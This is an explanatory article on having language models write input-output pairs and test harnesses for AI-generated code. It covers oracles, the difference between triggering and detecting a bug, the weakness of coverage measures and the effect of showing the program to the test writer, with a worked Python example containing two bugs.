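# Testing AI-written code with AI-written tests: input-output pairs and test harnesses

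## What a test needs in order to catch a bug

A software test runs a program on some input and checks what comes out. Programmers have long written such tests by hand. Since the early 2020s researchers have also had language models write them, often to check programs that a language model wrote in the first place. The tests come in two main formats. An input-output pair fixes one input and the one output expected for it. A test harness is a small program in its own right: it contains input generators, which produce the inputs, and an output verifier, which takes an input together with the program's output and decides whether that output is acceptable. (The scaffold of tools and prompts around an AI agent also goes by the name of harness, but it is a different thing.)

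### Why models test other models' code

Tests are needed mostly because AI writes so much code. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, subject to engineers' approval, up from 50% the previous fall (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI argued in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025) that coding systems quickly produce more than people can oversee thoroughly, and that nobody can simply assume the code is correct.

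Survey answers point the same way. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reported on a poll of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 45% of whom named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Developers do still read the code: 82% of respondents said that people manually review most or all AI-generated changes before merging them. But 58% said they understand the intent and not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. For that last group, the review is only as good as the tests. (A vendor of AI code review sponsored the poll, so the figures on overload probably deserve some discount.)

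Writing those tests by hand is slow. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, thought it unrealistic to expect users of a coding assistant to supply test cases for every problem. So a model tends to write the tests, quite possibly the same model that wrote the code. In the poll that Kerner described, 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that those agents wrote. If a model misreads the task while writing the program, it may misread it the same way while writing the tests, and then the tests will pass.

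The tester may also be less capable than the program it is testing. *HarnessLLM* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) trained models to write both formats and compared the results. It points out that a model writing input-output pairs has to work out each expected output itself, and that on a hard task it is often much worse at this than the program. The experiments also include a smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, testing programs written by one with 14 billion. A weaker model can still be a useful tester, because checking an answer can take less skill than finding it efficiently. For example, a slow program that tries every possibility is often easy to write, and on small inputs it can check the answers of a faster, more sophisticated program.

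### The problem in symbols

Liu and colleagues set the problem up as follows. Let *q* be the description of a task, which also settles which inputs are legal. Let *f* be the program under test and *g* the reference program, meaning a program that the experimenters take to be correct. Then *f* is buggy if

*f*(*x*) ≠ *g*(*x*) for at least one legal input *x*.

The test input must be legal. *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a function on numbers, for which 120 is a legal input and "apple" is not. A crash on "apple" is not a bug. Some testers therefore add an input validator, which is code that checks whether an input is legal.

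Under this definition, a single failing *x* proves that *f* is buggy, but even a thousand passed tests don't show that *f* is correct on the next input.

If testers had a correct program *g*, they would only need to find a good input *x* and compare two outputs. But *g* is usually missing, since anyone who had a correct program would have little reason to generate another. Tests instead use a verifier *v*(*x*, *y*), which returns 1 if it accepts *y* as the output for input *x* and 0 if it rejects it. For an input-output pair, the verifier returns 1 exactly when *y* equals the expected value that the tester wrote down. In a harness, *v* can be any code. It may compare the output with a fixed value or with the result of a second program, or it may check a property (also called an invariant), which is a condition that every correct output must meet, such as "the list is sorted".

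A test oracle is whatever decides that an output is right or wrong. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey of several decades of research by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to work by William Howden in 1978. They observe that great advances in generating inputs have not settled how to check the outputs. They also define an ideal oracle, the ground truth, which always gives the right answer, but add that nobody can know it except in trivial cases. In experiments, *g* stands in for the ground truth, and its reliability depends on how well the experimenters chose it.

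The formula's comparison of *f*(*x*) with *g*(*x*) is a simplification because it assumes that each input has only one right output. When a task allows several, two correct programs can disagree, and the comparison would label one of them buggy. A verifier that checks properties of the output avoids this problem.

### A small program with two bugs

The following task is one for which Liu and colleagues print a model-written harness. Given a non-empty list of integers, return the largest sum of a contiguous subarray whose elements are all different. A contiguous subarray is an unbroken stretch of the list, at least one element long. Here is an attempt at it:

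```python
def largest_sum(nums):
    best = 0                                   # bug A
    for start in range(len(nums)):
        total = 0
        for end in range(start, len(nums)):
            if end > start and nums[end] == nums[end - 1]:   # bug B
                break
            total += nums[end]
            best = max(best, total)
    return best
```

The program tries every starting point and extends the subarray to the right until it reaches a repeated value. This approach is sound, but the code has two bugs. Bug A is that `best` starts at 0. If every number in the list is negative, no sum exceeds 0, so the program returns 0 for `[-5, -3]` instead of -3. Bug B is that the check for repeats compares each element only with the one to its left. In `[1, 2, 1]` the two 1s are not adjacent, so the program adds up the whole list and returns 4 instead of 3.

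Now two input-output pairs for this program:

```text
[1, 2, 3]  ->  6     misses both bugs
[1, 2, 1]  ->  3     catches bug B
```

Both expected values are correct. The buggy program passes the first pair, which is the kind of example people use to check whether a program works. The second pair catches bug B but not bug A, which would need its own pair, such as `[-5, -3]` with -3.

A harness for the same program might look like this:

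```python
import random

def generate_input():
    lists = []
    for _ in range(200):
        length = random.randint(1, 4)
        lists.append([random.randint(-3, 3) for _ in range(length)])
    return lists

def check_output(nums, output):
    allowed = []
    for i in range(len(nums)):
        for j in range(i + 1, len(nums) + 1):
            part = nums[i:j]
            if len(set(part)) == len(part):    # no repeats anywhere
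                allowed.append(sum(part))
    assert output == max(allowed)
```

The generator produces 200 short random lists, the testing framework runs the program on each one and records the output, and `check_output` then checks each input-output pair. If the assertion in the last line fails for any pair, the harness reports a bug. The verifier uses brute force, listing every subarray, discarding those with repeats and taking the largest sum among the rest. This would be far too slow for a list of a million numbers, but that hardly matters for lists of four.

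Nobody had to think of `[1, 2, 1]` here or work out that the answer is 3, but catching the bugs now depends on chance. About 18% of the lists from this generator expose bug A, and about 3% expose bug B. A run of 200 lists misses bug B roughly once in 400 times, while a run of 20 would miss it more often than not. The narrow range of values helps a great deal. If the numbers ran from -1,000 to 1,000, lists this short would hardly ever contain a repeat, and bug B would probably go undetected.

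### Triggering a bug and detecting it

An input triggers a bug if the program's output on it is wrong. A test detects the bug if it also reports that output as wrong. A test can easily trigger a bug without detecting it. *Suggestions on Test Suite Improvements with Automatic Infection and Propagation Analysis* (2019) describes an older model from software testing with three conditions: execution must reach the fault, the fault must corrupt the program's state, and the corruption must spread to the output. Li and Offutt later added a fourth condition to the model, that the oracle must reveal the failure.

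Bug B shows each of these. Any list of two or more elements makes the program run the faulty comparison. On `[1, 2, 3]`, the comparison happens to give the right result because there are no repeats to overlook. On `[1, -5, 1]`, the program fails to stop at the second 1 and adds up a forbidden subarray. But that subarray sums to -3, which is less than the 1 the program has already found, so it still returns the correct answer, 1. The error reaches the output only when the forbidden sum is also the largest, as on `[1, 2, 1]`.

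The oracle must also reject the wrong output. Suppose a harness checks that the answer is at least as large as the largest element of the list. Every correct answer passes, because a single element is always an allowed subarray. But the check also accepts 4 for `[1, 2, 1]` and 0 for `[-5, -3]`, and no number of inputs will make it detect either bug. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) give the textbook example in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, a check that the output of a sorting function is in order. A sorting function that drops elements passes this check, so catching the bug requires a second check that the output contains the same elements as the input.

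A test can also fail a correct program, which is called a false alarm. The cause can be a wrong expected value, an illegal input, or a property that the task doesn't require. Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is right, and complete if it accepts everything that is right. The property about the largest element is complete but badly unsound. Barr and colleagues note that, in general, no oracle can be both sound and complete.

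### Three rates for scoring a test writer

Experimenters measure how well a model writes tests by giving it programs with known bugs and withholding the reference program. Prasad and colleagues did this for input-output pairs, measuring how often the input triggers the bug, how often the expected output is correct, and how often both are true of the same test. The last figure matters because inputs that trigger bugs tend to be awkward cases whose outputs are harder to predict, so a model can do well on either of the first two measures and still write few useful tests.

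Liu and colleagues adapted these measures so that they also fit harnesses. They count by response, meaning one complete answer from the test writer, which may hold several tests:

- The good input rate is the share of responses with at least one input that triggers the bug.
- The invalid test rate is the share of responses whose tests the reference program fails.
- The true bug rate is the share of responses whose tests the reference program passes and the buggy program fails.

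A program fails a response if it fails any test in it, so a single wrong expected value among ten good pairs makes the whole response invalid. The table shows the scores for five possible one-test responses to the buggy program above.

| Test | Triggers a bug? | Reference program | Buggy program | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `[1, 2, 3]` → 6 | no | passes | passes | none of the three |
| `[1, 2, 1]` → 3 | yes | passes | fails | good input, true bug |
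| `[1, 2, 1]` → 4 | yes | fails | passes | good input, invalid test |
| `[1, 2, 3]` → 5 | no | fails | fails | invalid test |
| `[1, 2, 1]`, answer at least the largest element | yes | passes | passes | good input |

The third row shows the shared mistake described earlier. A model that interprets "all different" as "no two neighbours equal" will write 4 as the expected output. The buggy program also outputs 4, so it passes the test. In the fourth row, both the buggy program and the correct reference program fail. Counting only the buggy program's failures would record this as a bug found, so the true bug rate also requires the reference program to pass.

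The true bug rate can never exceed the good input rate, because if the reference program passes a set of tests and the buggy program fails it, their outputs must differ on some input. The difference between the two rates is the share of responses that had a triggering input but a bad check. The invalid rate and the true bug rate cannot add up to more than 100%, because no response can be both invalid and a true bug.

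Calculating any of the three rates requires *g*, so they can be measured only in experiments. A developer who sees a test fail does not know which row of the table applies. The invalid test rate is the closest of the three to a false alarm rate, but it describes tests that a model wrote when given a buggy program. A model given a correct program might write different tests.

### Where the two formats come from

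Testing properties on generated inputs is much older than language models. *QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) describes a tool for the programming language Haskell. The tester writes a property as an ordinary function, and the tool tries it on random inputs, 100 by default. For example, reversing two joined lists should give the same result as reversing each list and joining them in the opposite order. When Claessen and Hughes deliberately left the order unchanged in the property, the tool found a counterexample on its first try, the lists `[2]` and `[-2, 1]`. The human still had to think of the property, and often had to write the code that generated the inputs.

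*CodeT* introduced the use of model-written input-output pairs to judge model-written code in 2022. Chen and colleagues had noticed that Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, solved 33.5% of a set of Python problems when it wrote one program per problem, but 77.4% when it wrote 100 and only one had to be correct. Codex often wrote a correct program, but it was difficult to pick that program out from the others. So they had the same model write input-output pairs, ran every program on every pair, and chose a program based on the agreement among the programs and pairs. To get the pairs, they showed the model the task with an empty function body, followed by a comment about checking the function's correctness and the start of an assertion for it to complete.

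Models have since taken over the human's part in *QuickCheck*-style testing as well. Naziri and colleagues had models write the properties, generators and oracles for ten large programs, including the database PostgreSQL and the compiler GCC. They filed 180 bug reports based on the tests, 44 of which duplicated reports that others had made independently. Of the remaining 136, the maintainers had confirmed 65 as real bugs, rejected 3 and not yet answered 68.

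## What the test writer should be shown

A model that writes tests can work from the task description, the program under test, or both. Nearly all published methods show the model the program in some form, as Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) point out in *On the risk of coding before testing*.

A tester who reads the line `best = 0` in the buggy `largest_sum` program will soon wonder what happens when every number is negative, and the comparison of `nums[end]` with `nums[end - 1]` suggests trying repeated numbers that are not adjacent. A tester who reads only the description gets much less of a hint.

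But a test also needs an expected output. If the model gets this by tracing the code, it will write 0 for `[-5, -3]`. It may justify the 0, because a starting value of 0 looks like a decision to allow the empty subarray, which the task rules out. The input in the pair `[-5, -3] -> 0` triggers bug A, but the buggy program passes the test and a correct program would fail it. A model that sees only the description can't copy the 0 from the code, so it is more likely to write -3.

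### Seeing the code helps to find inputs

Prasad and colleagues measured how much it helps to show the model the faulty program, using 170 programs with subtle bugs. In one prompt, they gave the model the problem description and asked for a valid input-output pair. In the other, they added the faulty program and asked for a pair that would make it fail. With the second prompt, the share of GPT-4o's inputs that triggered the bug rose from 24% to 55%, and the share of pairs with both a triggering input and the right output rose from 17% to 33%. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5 7B, also found more triggering inputs (40% instead of 26%), but it got more of the outputs wrong, so its share of pairs with both hardly changed.

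These models are from 2024, and the second prompt both added the code and told the model to break it. That instruction probably matters a lot. Most of the experiments below ask for tests without telling the model that the program is faulty, and in those experiments showing the code tends to make the tests worse.

### The program as an answer key

Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, showed models a Java method, a test for it and a correct assertion, and asked whether the assertion was correct. They then planted a small bug in the method and asked again. The assertion was still correct, but the models accepted it less often. With the whole class in the prompt, DeepSeek V3's acceptance rate fell from 55% to 39% and GPT-4o-mini's from 60% to 47%. Accuracy also fell by up to 15 points when the researchers replaced descriptive names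 in the tests with names like `test0` and `var0`, presumably because the models could infer some of the programmer's intent from the original names.

In their 2026 experiment, Konstantinou and colleagues had five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, write both the programs and the tests. They kept faulty programs whose bugs were not too obvious. Showing a model the program along with the description lowered the share of bugs its tests detected by 9 to 18 percentage points, depending on the model, and by 13 on average. Removing the description as well lowered the share by only 2 more points, which was not statistically significant, so the description apparently made little difference once the program was in the prompt.

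Models also detected fewer bugs when they had just written the faulty program in the same conversation. Their tests detected about 14% of the bugs, compared with 25% in a fresh conversation with only the description. Konstantinou and colleagues also tried asking the model to reason step by step, to check its own tests, or to summarise the code first, but none of these closed the gap. The survey *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) points out that text a model generates from the code is still derived from the code, so a summary doesn't avoid the problem.

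Seeing the program seems to make the test writer's expected outputs worse. Tests written from the description alone often triggered the fewest bugs but detected the most. On one of their three sets of tasks, the researchers also tried deliberately weakened descriptions, and tests written from these still did 11 to 14 points better than tests written from the program and the full description together.

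Older results are more mixed. *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tried eleven models. When the prompt contained the description and a faulty program, 47% of the tests were correct on average, compared with 67% to 78%, depending on the set of tasks, when it contained the description alone. The effect on finding bugs varied. On one set of tasks, adding the faulty program reduced the share of bugs that GPT-3.5's tests detected from 77% to 42%, while GPT-4's share barely changed, from about 80% to 79%. One reason for the mixed results may be that Huang and colleagues picked faulty programs at random, whereas Konstantinou and colleagues picked the one that failed the fewest tests. If a bug is easy to trigger, a suite with many wrong expected outputs can still contain a correct test that catches it.

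In *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation*, Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni (2025) gave models the inputs of tests for 36 real Java bugs and asked for the missing assertions. Adding the whole buggy class to the prompt raised the share of accurate assertions from 41% to 54%, but the entire gain appears to come from more assertions compiling (76%, up from 49%). Among the assertions that compiled, about 83% were accurate without the class and 70% with it. None of the prompts included a task description. Without the class, the models probably lacked the names and types they needed to write valid Java, and a tester can supply those as a list of function signatures, without the code inside.

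### Bugs that tests trigger but do not detect

In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) measured bug triggering and bug detection separately. They had the same five models write 233,300 Python programs for four sets of tasks, half from the original descriptions and half from versions with deliberate gaps or ambiguities.

A model then wrote extra tests to expose differences between each program and the reference program. The researchers counted a program as faulty if its output differed from the reference program's, whatever output the test expected. They found 73,785 faulty programs. Most of the bugs were easy to trigger, and about a third of the tests triggered the bug in the median program. The researchers discarded every program on which more than a quarter of the tests triggered the bug, which left 30,513. They kept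 only the hardest of these for each task and model, 6,066 in all.

Models then wrote a new pool of tests for these programs, this time after seeing the faulty code. The table gives the results for each pool as a whole.

| Set of tasks | Bugs triggered | Bugs detected |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 31.6% | 3.2% |
| MBPP | 37.6% | 2.7% |
| NaturalCodeBench | 53.2% | 8.0% |
| BigCodeBench | 62.3% | 4.3% |

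Out of every 100 bugs that the tests triggered, they detected somewhere between 7 and 15.

These rates are for hard bugs, each selected because at least three quarters of the earlier tests had missed it, so 32% is not the chance of triggering an ordinary bug in generated code. This selection affects the gap between the two columns less, because it considered only whether tests triggered the bug, not whether their expected outputs were right. It may still widen the gap a little if the rare inputs that trigger a hard bug also have the outputs that are hardest to work out.

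The tool that wrote the tests may have widened the gap further. Hamidi and colleagues and Konstantinou and colleagues both used LLM-Plain, a simple generator that runs its tests and has the model repair the invalid ones. Konstantinou and colleagues restricted the repairs to compilation errors, while Hamidi and colleagues kept the default settings. If the default also repairs tests that fail on the program, the model will have replaced some correct expected outputs with the faulty program's own.

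### Coverage is a poor guide

Testers often judge a set of tests by how thoroughly it exercises the program. Statement coverage is the share of the program's statements that the tests execute. Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that they reach, such as the true and false sides of an `if`. Mutation testing makes small changes to the program and counts how many of the changed versions, called mutants, give a different output from the original on at least one test.

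On `largest_sum`, the single pair `[1, 1] -> 1` achieves full statement and branch coverage. It runs every line, and the `if` condition comes out both true and false. But the buggy program correctly returns 1, so the test triggers neither bug. Mutation testing can do better. Suppose a mutant starts `best` at -1 instead of 0. Its output differs from the original's only when every number in the list is negative, so exposing the mutant requires such a list, which triggers bug A. But the tester may still write down 0 as the expected output.

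Hamidi and colleagues compared statement coverage, branch coverage and mutation testing. For each measure, they drew tests from each pool at random and kept a test only if it raised the score, until the selection scored as high as the whole pool. They did this 100 times per bug. On average, the selections triggered 33% of the bugs with statement coverage, 39% with branch coverage and 32% with mutation testing, and detected 1% to 2% with each measure. Random selections with the same number of tests did almost as well.

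Even the small lead of branch coverage is doubtful. On MBPP, the tests selected for branch coverage triggered about 50% of the bugs, while the full pools they came from triggered only 38%. A subset of a pool cannot trigger more bugs than the full pool, so either one of these figures is wrong or they were counted differently.

Coverage did not explain the results of Konstantinou and colleagues either. Most of their test suites, including those that detected few bugs, covered more than 95% of the lines. According to *LLM-Based Test Generation*, coverage and mutation scores can help compare models when the code is probably correct, but they are less reliable when the goal is to find bugs already in the code.

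### Rewriting the expected outputs with the code hidden

Hamidi and colleagues also tried to repair the oracles. They kept the inputs of the tests that triggered a bug and had a model write new assertions from the task description, without seeing the program. For the tests selected by mutation testing, the detection rate rose from 1.8% to 8.5%, averaged over the models and sets of tasks. The best result was for GPT-5-mini on BigCodeBench, where the rate rose from 1% to 29%. But the tests in that case triggered 77% of the bugs, so most of the triggered bugs still went undetected.

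Strangely, the tests selected by statement and branch coverage had identical detection rates before and after, for all five models and all four sets of tasks. Hamidi and colleagues attribute this to the new assertions leaving the inputs unchanged. That would explain an unchanged triggering rate, but detection depends on the assertions, and the tests selected by mutation testing improved even though their inputs were unchanged too. The coverage-selected tests triggered a third or more of the bugs and detected almost none of them, so better assertions could have helped. More likely, those selections didn't include the rewritten tests, or the table repeats the old figures. The gain from hiding the code is plausible, given what Konstantinou and colleagues found, but the estimate of its size here comes from one of three comparisons.

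### Tests that protect a bug

A wrong expected output does more damage if the test stays in the project. Programmers keep their tests and rerun them after every change to catch anything that has stopped working. This is called regression testing, and it assumes the code was right when the tests were written.

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, studied what happens when that assumption is false. They took 145 past changes to three Python libraries (SciPy, Qiskit and pandas) and planted small bugs in the changed code. They kept only bugs that the project's own tests missed and that a model-written test could detect. They then gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the code from before the change and the faulty code from after it, and had it write tests to cover the changed lines.

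Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the bug by failing on the faulty code and passing on the correct code. In one SciPy example, the planted bug inverted a check for a missing optimizer, so a call with default settings raised an error, and the generated test asserted that it should. Another 41% to 70% of the tests passed on both versions, which is one more reason not to trust coverage.

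Charoosaei and colleagues took the tests that had recorded a bug as correct behavior and followed them through as many as 49 later changes to the project. At the end, 83% to 91% of them still passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Nearly all the others no longer did, because someone had rewritten the code that contained the bug. A developer who fixes such a bug gets a false alarm from the test and may conclude that the fix is wrong.

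Part of the imbalance arises because these tools run each new test and have the model revise it until it passes on the current code. A test that reveals a bug fails on that code, so the tool revises it or throws it away. Charoosaei and colleagues could count revealing tests only because they kept the ones that still failed after six rounds. The bugs in their study were artificial and a single model wrote the tests, so the percentages may not hold in other settings. But any generator that requires tests to pass on the current code will have this problem, however capable the model is.

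### Working from requirements alone

Ma and Eisty (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, did the opposite. For ten real bugs in a Java library, they described in plain language what the program should do. Five models turned these requirements into oracles, and were shown only the names and types from the code that they needed to write oracles that compile. The best oracles, from DeepSeek-V3, agreed with the researchers' own on 89% of the test cases on average, and with the program on 86%.

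Four of the five models agreed more often with the requirement than with the program, as they should. The differences were only 2 to 3 points, but large differences were hardly possible because the researchers' oracle and the program agreed about 96% of the time.

Ten bugs from one library is a very small sample, and Ma and Eisty present the work as a pilot. They also derived the requirements from the bug fixes, so each one described the behaviour that the program had got wrong, which ordinary task descriptions rarely do. Even with these requirements, every model did badly on one of the bugs, where the right answer depended on counting the digits of a number.

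### Two prompts instead of one

In practice, it makes sense to split the job. When the model is looking for inputs, show it the program and tell it that the program may be wrong. Then start a new conversation to decide what the outputs should be, and include the description, the function signatures and the inputs, but leave out the program. For `largest_sum`, the first conversation might produce `[-5, -3]` and `[1, 2, 1]`. The second has only the task to go by, and nothing in it suggests 0 or 4. For a harness, the model can write the input generator in the first conversation and the output verifier in the second. (Some testing agents go further and never see the program at all.)

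The program must also not influence the expected outputs through a repair loop. If a test fails, the tool can ask the model to fix a syntax error in the test, but it should not ask for a new expected output that makes the test pass.

None of these experiments tried the whole arrangement. The rewritten assertions of Hamidi and colleagues come closest, but they started from inputs that a reference program had already shown to trigger a bug, and a developer has no reference program to select inputs this way. If there is room for only one prompt, showing the model the description alone is probably safer, unless the model is strong and the prompt explicitly asks it to break the program, as in the experiment by Prasad and colleagues. Hiding the program keeps the model from copying a wrong answer, but the model still has to work out the right one.

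## Writing input-output pairs and getting the expected output right

When a model writes a wrong test, the mistake is usually in the expected output. For a preliminary study in *Nexus* (2025), researchers had GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, write tests for seven sets of programming tasks and examined the incorrect ones by hand. In every set, at most about a fifth of the incorrect tests had a bad input, and the rest had a wrong expected output.

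### The procedure

1. Ask for a few inputs, each short enough to solve by hand and each aimed at a different possible mistake.
2. In a new conversation without the program, ask for the output of each input, derived step by step from the task description.
3. Run the program on the inputs and compare.

For `[1, 2, 1]`, the second step means listing the subarrays. The single elements sum to 1, 2 and 1, the two pairs of neighbours sum to 3 each, and the whole list doesn't count because it repeats the 1. The answer is 3. The third step needs only a few lines of code:

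```python
pairs = [([1, 2, 1], 3), ([-5, -3], -3), ([4], 4), ([2, 2], 2)]

for nums, expected in pairs:
    actual = largest_sum(nums)
    if actual != expected:
        print(nums, "expected", expected, "got", actual)
```

The script reports failures on `[1, 2, 1]` and `[-5, -3]`, and a developer can confirm both by eye in a few seconds.

A prompt in *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests* (2026) tells the tester to choose an input it can reliably work through, compute the output step by step, and change the input if unsure of the answer. This should make the expected outputs more accurate, but it may also steer the model towards inputs like `[1, 2, 3]`, which are easy to solve and catch no bugs. It is better to ask for short but awkward inputs, such as `[1, 2, 1]`, which is the same length but repeats a value.

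### Where pairs work and where they break

Pairs are the better choice for small boundary cases, such as a list with one element or a list of negative numbers, when the task has one right answer that a person can check at a glance. They also make good documentation, since a reader can see what the program should do without reading any test code.

Input-output pairs that a model writes out directly are poorly suited to testing large inputs. *rStar-Coder* (2025), which built a large set of programming-contest problems, compared inputs that GPT-4o wrote out directly with inputs generated by code that GPT-4o wrote. The directly written inputs mostly had sizes of up to 100, and none went above 1,000, whereas the code produced sizes of up to 100,000. Some faults appear only at that scale. On a list of 100,000 different numbers, `largest_sum` would go through its inner loop about 5 billion times,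 but no pair that fits comfortably in a prompt would reveal how slow it is.

Even when the input is short, a long calculation can lead to a wrong expected output, because the model can make a mistake at any step. Some tasks also have several correct answers. If the task asked for the subarray itself instead of its sum, both `[1, 2]` and `[2, 1]` would be correct for `[1, 2, 1]`, and a test that accepted only one would fail a correct program that returned the other.

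### Why long suites fail

Suppose that each expected output is right with probability *p*, and that the errors are independent. A correct program passes the first pair with probability *p*, the first two with probability *p* × *p*, and all *k* pairs with probability

*p*<sup>*k*</sup>.

*CVeDRL* (2026) uses the same formula in its analysis of test suites. The table gives some values.

| Each output right | 3 pairs | 10 pairs | 20 pairs |
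|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 0.1% | about 0% |
| 70% | 34% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 73% | 35% | 12% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% | 82% |

The 70% row is realistic for many 2025 models. In *Aligning Requirement for Large Language Model's Code Generation* (2025), 60% to 73% of model-written test cases agreed with the reference program, depending on the model and the task set.

Extra pairs do have a benefit, because each one is another chance to trigger the bug. Suppose that an input triggers the bug with probability *t*, whether or not its expected output is right. A response then counts towards the true bug rate if all its outputs are right and at least one input triggers the bug, which has probability

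*p*<sup>*k*</sup> × (1 − (1 − *t*)<sup>*k*</sup>).

With *p* = 0.9 and *t* = 0.2, this rate is 18% for one pair, peaks at 40% for five, and falls to 31% for ten and 12% for twenty. With *p* = 0.99, it peaks at 83% with 14 pairs. These figures are somewhat too high, because inputs that trigger bugs tend to have outputs that are harder to get right. Liu and colleagues also found that models usually do better with this format when they write fewer pairs.

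The decay matters most when a tool rejects any program that fails a single pair. If a developer looks into each failure separately, one wrong pair among twenty causes one false alarm, and the other nineteen are still useful.

### Errors that come together

Real errors are not independent. Some tasks are harder than others, and a model that misreads a task may get most of that task's expected outputs wrong. Suppose a model is always right on half of all tasks and right 80% of the time on the other half. Its average is still 90%, but the chance that all ten pairs in a suite are right is 55%, compared with 35% if errors were independent. For twenty pairs, the chance is 51% instead of 12%. In the extreme case, where each suite is entirely right or entirely wrong, the chance stays at 90% however many pairs there are.

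Correlation makes long suites look better than *p*<sup>*k*</sup> predicts, but it also makes the remaining errors harder to find. A model that forbids only equal neighbours will give 4 for `[1, 2, 1]`, 7 for `[2, 3, 2]` and so on, and the pairs will look consistent with each other.

Asking the model to check its own pairs is only of limited help. In *Coding Triangle* (2025), models judged whether test cases were correct. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, accepted up to 90% of the official cases, all of which were correct. When models judged cases they had written themselves, their most common mistake was to accept a wrong one.

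An expected output can also come from a source other than the model's own reasoning. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a literature review, separates the source of an oracle from its form. This distinction is useful for input-output pairs because `[1, 2, 1] -> 3` looks the same whether a model reasoned its way to the 3, a trusted program returned it, or it was the most common output of several programs.

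### The model's own calculation

*Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) measures how often small models calculate expected outputs correctly. The researchers used contest problems, for which they could get several accepted programs (programs that had passed all of the contest's own tests). They tested a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder with a little extra training, and the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 with its reasoning mode switched off. Each model saw the problem statement and up to three examples, and wrote up to three input-output pairs per call. The researchers repeated everything with three random seeds.

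They used 142 problems on which they had developed their method and 114 from another benchmark, for which they fixed the procedure in advance. To score an expected output, they ran every accepted program on the input. If the programs all agreed, they checked whether the model's expected output matched.

| Problems | Model | Outputs that match | Calls with every pair confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 7B | 44% | 4.8% |
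| Development | 9B | 59% | 11.5% |
| External | 7B | 28% | 2.5% |
| External | 9B | 50% | 5.1% |

With three pairs per call, *p*<sup>*k*</sup> predicts about 2% and 13% for the external problems. The 9B model falls well short of the rate predicted for it, most likely because the match rate covers only inputs on which the accepted programs agree. A call with even one illegal input often cannot be fully confirmed, however good the model's arithmetic is.

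These are small models, and neither was reasoning at length. Frontier models are much better at the calculation. In *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026) gave models a program's source code and an input, and asked them what the program would print, without letting them run anything. Most of the 400 cases came from hard contest problems, and each had two inputs, one with a longer execution than the other.

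| Model | Reasoning | Shorter execution | Longer execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | high | 93% | 77% |
| GPT-5.6 | minimal | 46% | 33% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | high | 92% | 71% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | off | 19% | 15% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | high | 82% | 44% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | off | 12% | 13% |

Models are much better at working out expected outputs with reasoning switched on, so it should be on for this task. Even then, the number of answers and the length of the code matter. If errors were independent, ten answers that each had a 93% chance of being right would all be right 48% of the time, and at 77% each, only 7% of the time. On 30 inputs to a long network-optimisation routine, the best model got 6 of 120 questions right and the others got none.

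The models in this experiment were given the correct code. A test writer has to understand the task first and then choose a way to solve it, which leaves more room for error, but can choose far smaller inputs than these. Benchmark scores may also overstate how well models predict outputs. *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) reports that models score close to the maximum on a standard set of short output-prediction examples, but their scores drop sharply when researchers keep the programs and change the inputs.

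It is still hard to both find an input that triggers a real bug and get its expected output right. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) asked models for a test that fails on a buggy program and passes on the developer's fix. GPT-5 succeeded in 48% of cases, DeepSeek in 35% and Claude in 31%. Some failures must come from inputs that didn't trigger the bug, so these figures understate how often the expected outputs were right.

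### One reference program

If a trusted program for the task exists, the tester can run it on each input and record the output, which avoids the mistakes that come from losing track partway through a calculation. The trusted program can be an older version of the software, a slow but simple implementation, or an accepted program from a contest. *rStar-Coder* uses this method for its expert-written problems and assumes that the reference program is correct.

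The reference program may have bugs. A less obvious problem is that it can also return an output for an illegal input. The `largest_sum` task requires a non-empty list. Given `[]`, one correct program might return 0 while another crashes because it takes the maximum of an empty list. Both behaviors are acceptable because the task doesn't define a result for empty lists. But if the first program supplies the expected output, the second fails the test and appears to have a bug. An input validator would reject this input.

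Liang and colleagues found that illegal inputs can badly distort an experiment. They compared two ways of producing tests. One used the inputs from a single call to the model, and the other, which they call evolution, added six mechanically altered versions of those inputs. In both, one accepted program supplied the expected outputs. They split a collection of real faulty submissions in half and kept up to three tests that together caught the most programs in one half. They then counted how many programs those tests caught in the other half.

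Evolution had little or no advantage over the single call once the researchers ran the chosen tests on the other accepted programs as well, and removed every test on which any of them crashed or disagreed. The gain in the share of faulty programs caught was then between -1.5 and 2.2 percentage points. Before this check, it had appeared to be 10.6 to 13.4 points, depending on the model and the set of problems. Relying on a single reference program had inflated the gain by 9.5 to 14.9 points.

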